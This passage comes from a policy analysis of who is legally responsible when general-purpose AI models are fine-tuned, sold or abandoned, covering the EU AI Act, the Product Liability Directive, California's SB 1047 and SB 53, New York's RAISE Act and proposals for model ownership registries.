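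Two companies can also together exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk without either exceeding it alone. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. If one company had done both, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ would have triggered the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company added only 31 percent of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third test. The April draft had a rule based on the combined total, which Hacker and Holweg approved of because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting up the work. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such rule.

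*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether to regulate a model's original developer or the companies and individuals who modify it. Modifiers are numerous, spread across the world and often small, and they may lack the information about the original model that they need to judge a change. The original developer has more money and knowledge, but it can't predict every modification, and a duty to prevent harmful ones might lead it to forbid useful ones as well. The paper recommends starting with guidance for both groups and duties on the original developer, and adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

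### Who counts as the modifier, and what a sale changes

The one-third test applies only to someone other than the original provider. If that provider fine-tunes its own model, or pays a contractor to do it, the result is legally the same model, and the provider must keep its documents up to date. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final text made this explicit. It can be harder to say who made a change when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The customer chooses the training examples, but the developer holds the weights, and the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

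A developer outside Europe can clearly exclude its model from the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider of the whole model and is responsible even for training it had no part in. It may be unable to document that training unless the developer helps.

The guidelines give no example of one company selling a model to another after release. Buying all the original provider's shares causes no difficulty, since the provider still exists. But a company that buys only the weights didn't develop the model and may not have changed it, so it doesn't clearly fit the definition of a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company which puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model should count as the provider, because the Act has such a rule for high-risk AI systems. On that view, the hospital software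 company would become the provider when it renamed the medical model, but a buyer that kept the old name might not.

For a medical product, the separate rules on high-risk systems may matter more than the one-third test. These rules cover complete products, such as software that helps a doctor choose a dose, rather than the model inside. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one or gives another system a high-risk purpose, however little compute it uses. The earlier provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. After the Digital Omnibus, these rules apply to AI safety components in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown adds that a system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes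 significantly afterwards.

Companies can use a licence to settle some of the uncertainty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests terms that limit what a customer may change, let the developer audit the customer, and make the customer pay any fine the developer incurs because of the customer's breach. The licence can also state that a customer that releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Such terms divide the costs between the two companies, but they don't bind a regulator or an injured patient.

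A developer that uses licence terms to keep some control over successors can lose its exemption for open models. Under that exemption, a provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

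### Who pays for harm in the EU

The AI Act's fines go to the state, so an injured person has to seek compensation under other laws. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. It doesn't cover defamation or discrimination, which remain under national law.

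A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available to others, counts as a manufacturer too. Courts first look to the product safety rules for that kind of product to decide whether a change is substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and creates or increases a danger.

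A court might therefore treat the 0.07 percent fine-tuning run as substantial if it made the medical model recommend dangerous doses. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should supply the definition, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would be simple, but the result depends on which test the courts adopt. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would be a manufacturer under the Commission's test, while many more would be under Hacker and Holweg's risk test. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act and don't cover liability, so the courts are free to hold a modifier liable even if it isn't a provider.

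The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that were there when it sold the model, even if someone else has since changed it. It may also be liable for a later defect that comes from something it controls, such as an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part its change didn't affect.

The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Courts will have to decide whether an open licence such as Apache 2.0 counts as consent to every change. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

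Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing responsibility by asking the original and modified models the same questions. Suppose examiners put 2,000 dosing questions to both. If the original gives 2 dangerous answers and the modified version gives 60, the modification almost certainly caused most of the danger, and the company that modified the model should pay. If both give about 60, the fault was in the original. If the original gives 30 and the modified version gives 60, both companies contributed, and the patient could claim the full amount from either company, after which the two would argue about their shares.

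Such a comparison needs an exact copy of the original, so a developer that has deleted its old model may have lost this defence. The companies hold nearly all the evidence, but the directive lets a court order them to disclose it to the claimant. If a defect or its role in the harm is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Under national negligence law, the claimant usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease that burden for AI but later withdrew it.

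The directive also provides that if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable. If there is no such company, a distributor can be liable unless it names its supplier, or a liable company in the EU, within a month of being asked. Member states may also use compensation schemes when everyone responsible is insolvent or no longer exists. These rules were written for products that pass through shops and warehouses, and they work less well for a model downloaded from a stranger.

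### California's vetoed bill

American states have taken a different approach, based mainly on the size of the developer. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with their "derivatives", including exact copies, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that the derivative wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

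The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. This was one of its most disputed parts, because no one can switch off a published model. The final text limited the duty to training runs and copies the developer controlled, so a developer of open weights could comply by being able to stop its own service, even if thousands of other copies kept running.

Opponents still feared that the duty of care would discourage open releases. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers couldn't predict every use of their models and would hold back to protect themselves. The bill's supporters answered that it required only reasonable care, and that developers who publish a dangerous model know they can't take it back. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones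 could be equally dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown duty and no general duty of care for derivatives. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff.

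This makes a company's security promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copies a frontier model and uses it quietly would therefore not trigger that provision. By the time someone was hurt, the copy might have changed hands several times, and the developer might not connect it with the harm.

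There is little reason to wait for an injury before telling officials that a dangerous model has been stolen. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if no one had been hurt. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. Developers may worry that early reports will reveal weaknesses to other attackers or cause panic over a false alarm. Confidential reporting can address most of these concerns, and SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

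New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mostly follows California's definitions, including the revenue test and the narrow rule on stolen weights, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

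Such a statement helps a regulator find the people behind a company, for example after a takeover. But it doesn't list the company's models or show who holds each copy of the weights. If a developer sold one old model and kept the rest of its business, the developer would still have the same owners.

Under the 2025 text of the RAISE Act, if a developer transferred all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the responsible developer. This clause wouldn't have applied to a licence-and-hire deal like the one between Microsoft and Inflection, because Inflection kept its rights. The clause was part of the definition of a large developer. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with one modelled on SB 53, which has no such clause. A seller can therefore rely on the 2025 wording to move its duties to a buyer only if the amended act repeats it.

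SB 53 has no transfer clause, so its duties may not pass to a model's buyer. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Suppose a failing laboratory sells its best unreleased weights to an investment fund that has never trained anything. Read literally, the law wouldn't require the fund to publish a framework or protect the weights. Even if a court counted the fund as a developer, its revenue might be too low for those duties to apply. Adding a transfer clause like New York's, without a revenue test for whoever takes over such a model, would close most of the gap.

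Both states' laws may also be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

### When a buyer inherits liability in the United States

Under existing American case law, a company that buys another company's assets usually doesn't take on the seller's liability for defective products. The main exceptions are when the buyer agreed to take it on, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is just a continuation of the seller, or the sale defrauded people with claims against the seller.

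California added another exception in *Ray v. Alad*, a 1977 case about a man who fell from a defective ladder. The manufacturer had sold its factory, name and customer list and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name. The California Supreme Court let the injured man sue the buyer, partly because the sale had left him nobody else to sue, and partly because it was fair for a company that benefits from a product's goodwill to bear the product's risks.

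By the same reasoning, a buyer that keeps selling a medical model under its old name might be liable for harm the model caused before the sale. Most other states haven't adopted this exception. A court would also have to treat the model as a product rather than a service, and American courts haven't settled which it is.

Two Senate bills from September 2025 deal with parts of the problem. The AI LEAD Act, by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create federal product liability for AI systems. A company that deploys another company's system could be liable as the developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States whom people could sue. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the most advanced systems join a government testing programme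 before release. The Energy Department could ask them for code, training data and weights. As introduced, neither bill assigns an owner to a model whose developer has closed.

### Proposals for one accountable owner

A law could require every powerful model to have a registered owner, much as aircraft do. The owner would list the model's name, its parent model, the hashes of its main files and the name of the person responsible for it. Regulators would then know whom to contact about a fault, and a buyer could check whether the seller owns the model.

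Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary scheme in which developers would deposit an unmodified copy of each general-purpose model in a reference repository, and companies that change models would record the main features of their versions in a second register. A developer that didn't deposit a copy could face a legal presumption that its original model caused the harm. It could rebut the presumption by letting a neutral examiner test the model in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation, but it would give developers a reason to take part. Because the repository would hold many valuable models, it would be an obvious target for thieves. For private weights, it would be safer to deposit only hashes and leave the files with the developer, under a duty to preserve them.

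Registration could also decide when legal duties pass from seller to buyer. The seller would stay responsible until the buyer had registered, accepted the duties and shown that it could run, change and shut down its copy. This would prevent a period in which each company believes the other is responsible. It would also give the seller a reason to hand over tests and signing keys promptly.

A seller might still get rid of a risky model by selling it to a company with no money. The offshore oil industry has faced the same problem with old wells. In American federal waters, a company that sells its share in a well generally remains liable for the cost of closing the facilities that existed during its ownership, if later owners can't pay. A similar rule for models could, for a set period such as five years after the sale, keep the seller liable for defects it left behind. The seller shouldn't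 be liable for the buyer's changes, because it can't see or stop them.

Abandoned models need a different solution, because the company that should have named a new owner may no longer exist. The law could make a bankruptcy trustee responsible for the model until it is sold or its deletion is verified. If nobody bought the model, a public archive or a trustee paid in advance could take over. Storage would be cheap, so most of the money would go on staff to keep the files secure, answer requests for evidence and warn users about faults.

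If the abandoned model had open weights, this default owner couldn't recall the model or control the people running it. The owner could keep the original for comparison and maintain one public page listing known faults. Making the owner pay for harm done by copies it never controlled would be unfair, and no sensible organisation would accept the role on those terms.

Shared liability, as in the dosing example, would leave fewer gaps than relying on one owner, but a wealthy developer could have to pay for a bankrupt modifier's mistakes. Testing the unmodified model for the same fault, as Hacker and Holweg suggest, would limit that risk. A workable law could require one registered owner to respond to a regulator and also provide that several companies may have to compensate a victim.

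### Open research, concentrated power and unknown holders

Registering every model would burden researchers for little benefit. Laufer and colleagues studied records of about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. If registering one took an hour, registering them all would take about 930 people working full-time for a year. Many of the models belong to students and hobbyists who would stop publishing rather than accept legal duties. A register could avoid most of these problems by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and smaller ones whose makers have found a specific dangerous ability in testing. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act also exempted universities doing academic research.

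A threshold has the opposite weakness, as Newsom's veto showed, because it can miss a small model that is dangerous but untested. Regulators could require registration after they discover a dangerous ability. They would act late, perhaps after the model's weights were public, but they would not have made every student register first.

A system built around accountable owners could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers, insurance and security staff, so they might be the only ones able to own a powerful model. A government with a register of owners would know whom to pressure, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that officials may punish a developer for its conditions of use. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving the register and the power to shut models down to different bodies, and by requiring a court order before an official can force an owner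 to change or withdraw a model. They can also scale fees and duties to a model's risk, so that a small laboratory with a modest model pays little. Scaling would help less if the main cost is insurance, because private companies set its price.

Thieves and people who want to hide a model won't register it, and neither will many people who downloaded one years ago and forgot about it. If the model fits on a laptop, the law can do little about this until someone causes harm and investigators find the copy. The largest models need many specialised processors, which most holders have to rent. When a customer rents enough processors to run a very large model, the cloud company could ask which model it is and who is responsible for it. This would need careful limits. Williams and colleagues warn that rules can fall hardest on small developers, and a cloud company shouldn't have to read its customers'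 files to find out what they are running. A thief could lie or use their own hardware, but prosecutors could charge a thief who lied before they could prove how the thief got the weights.
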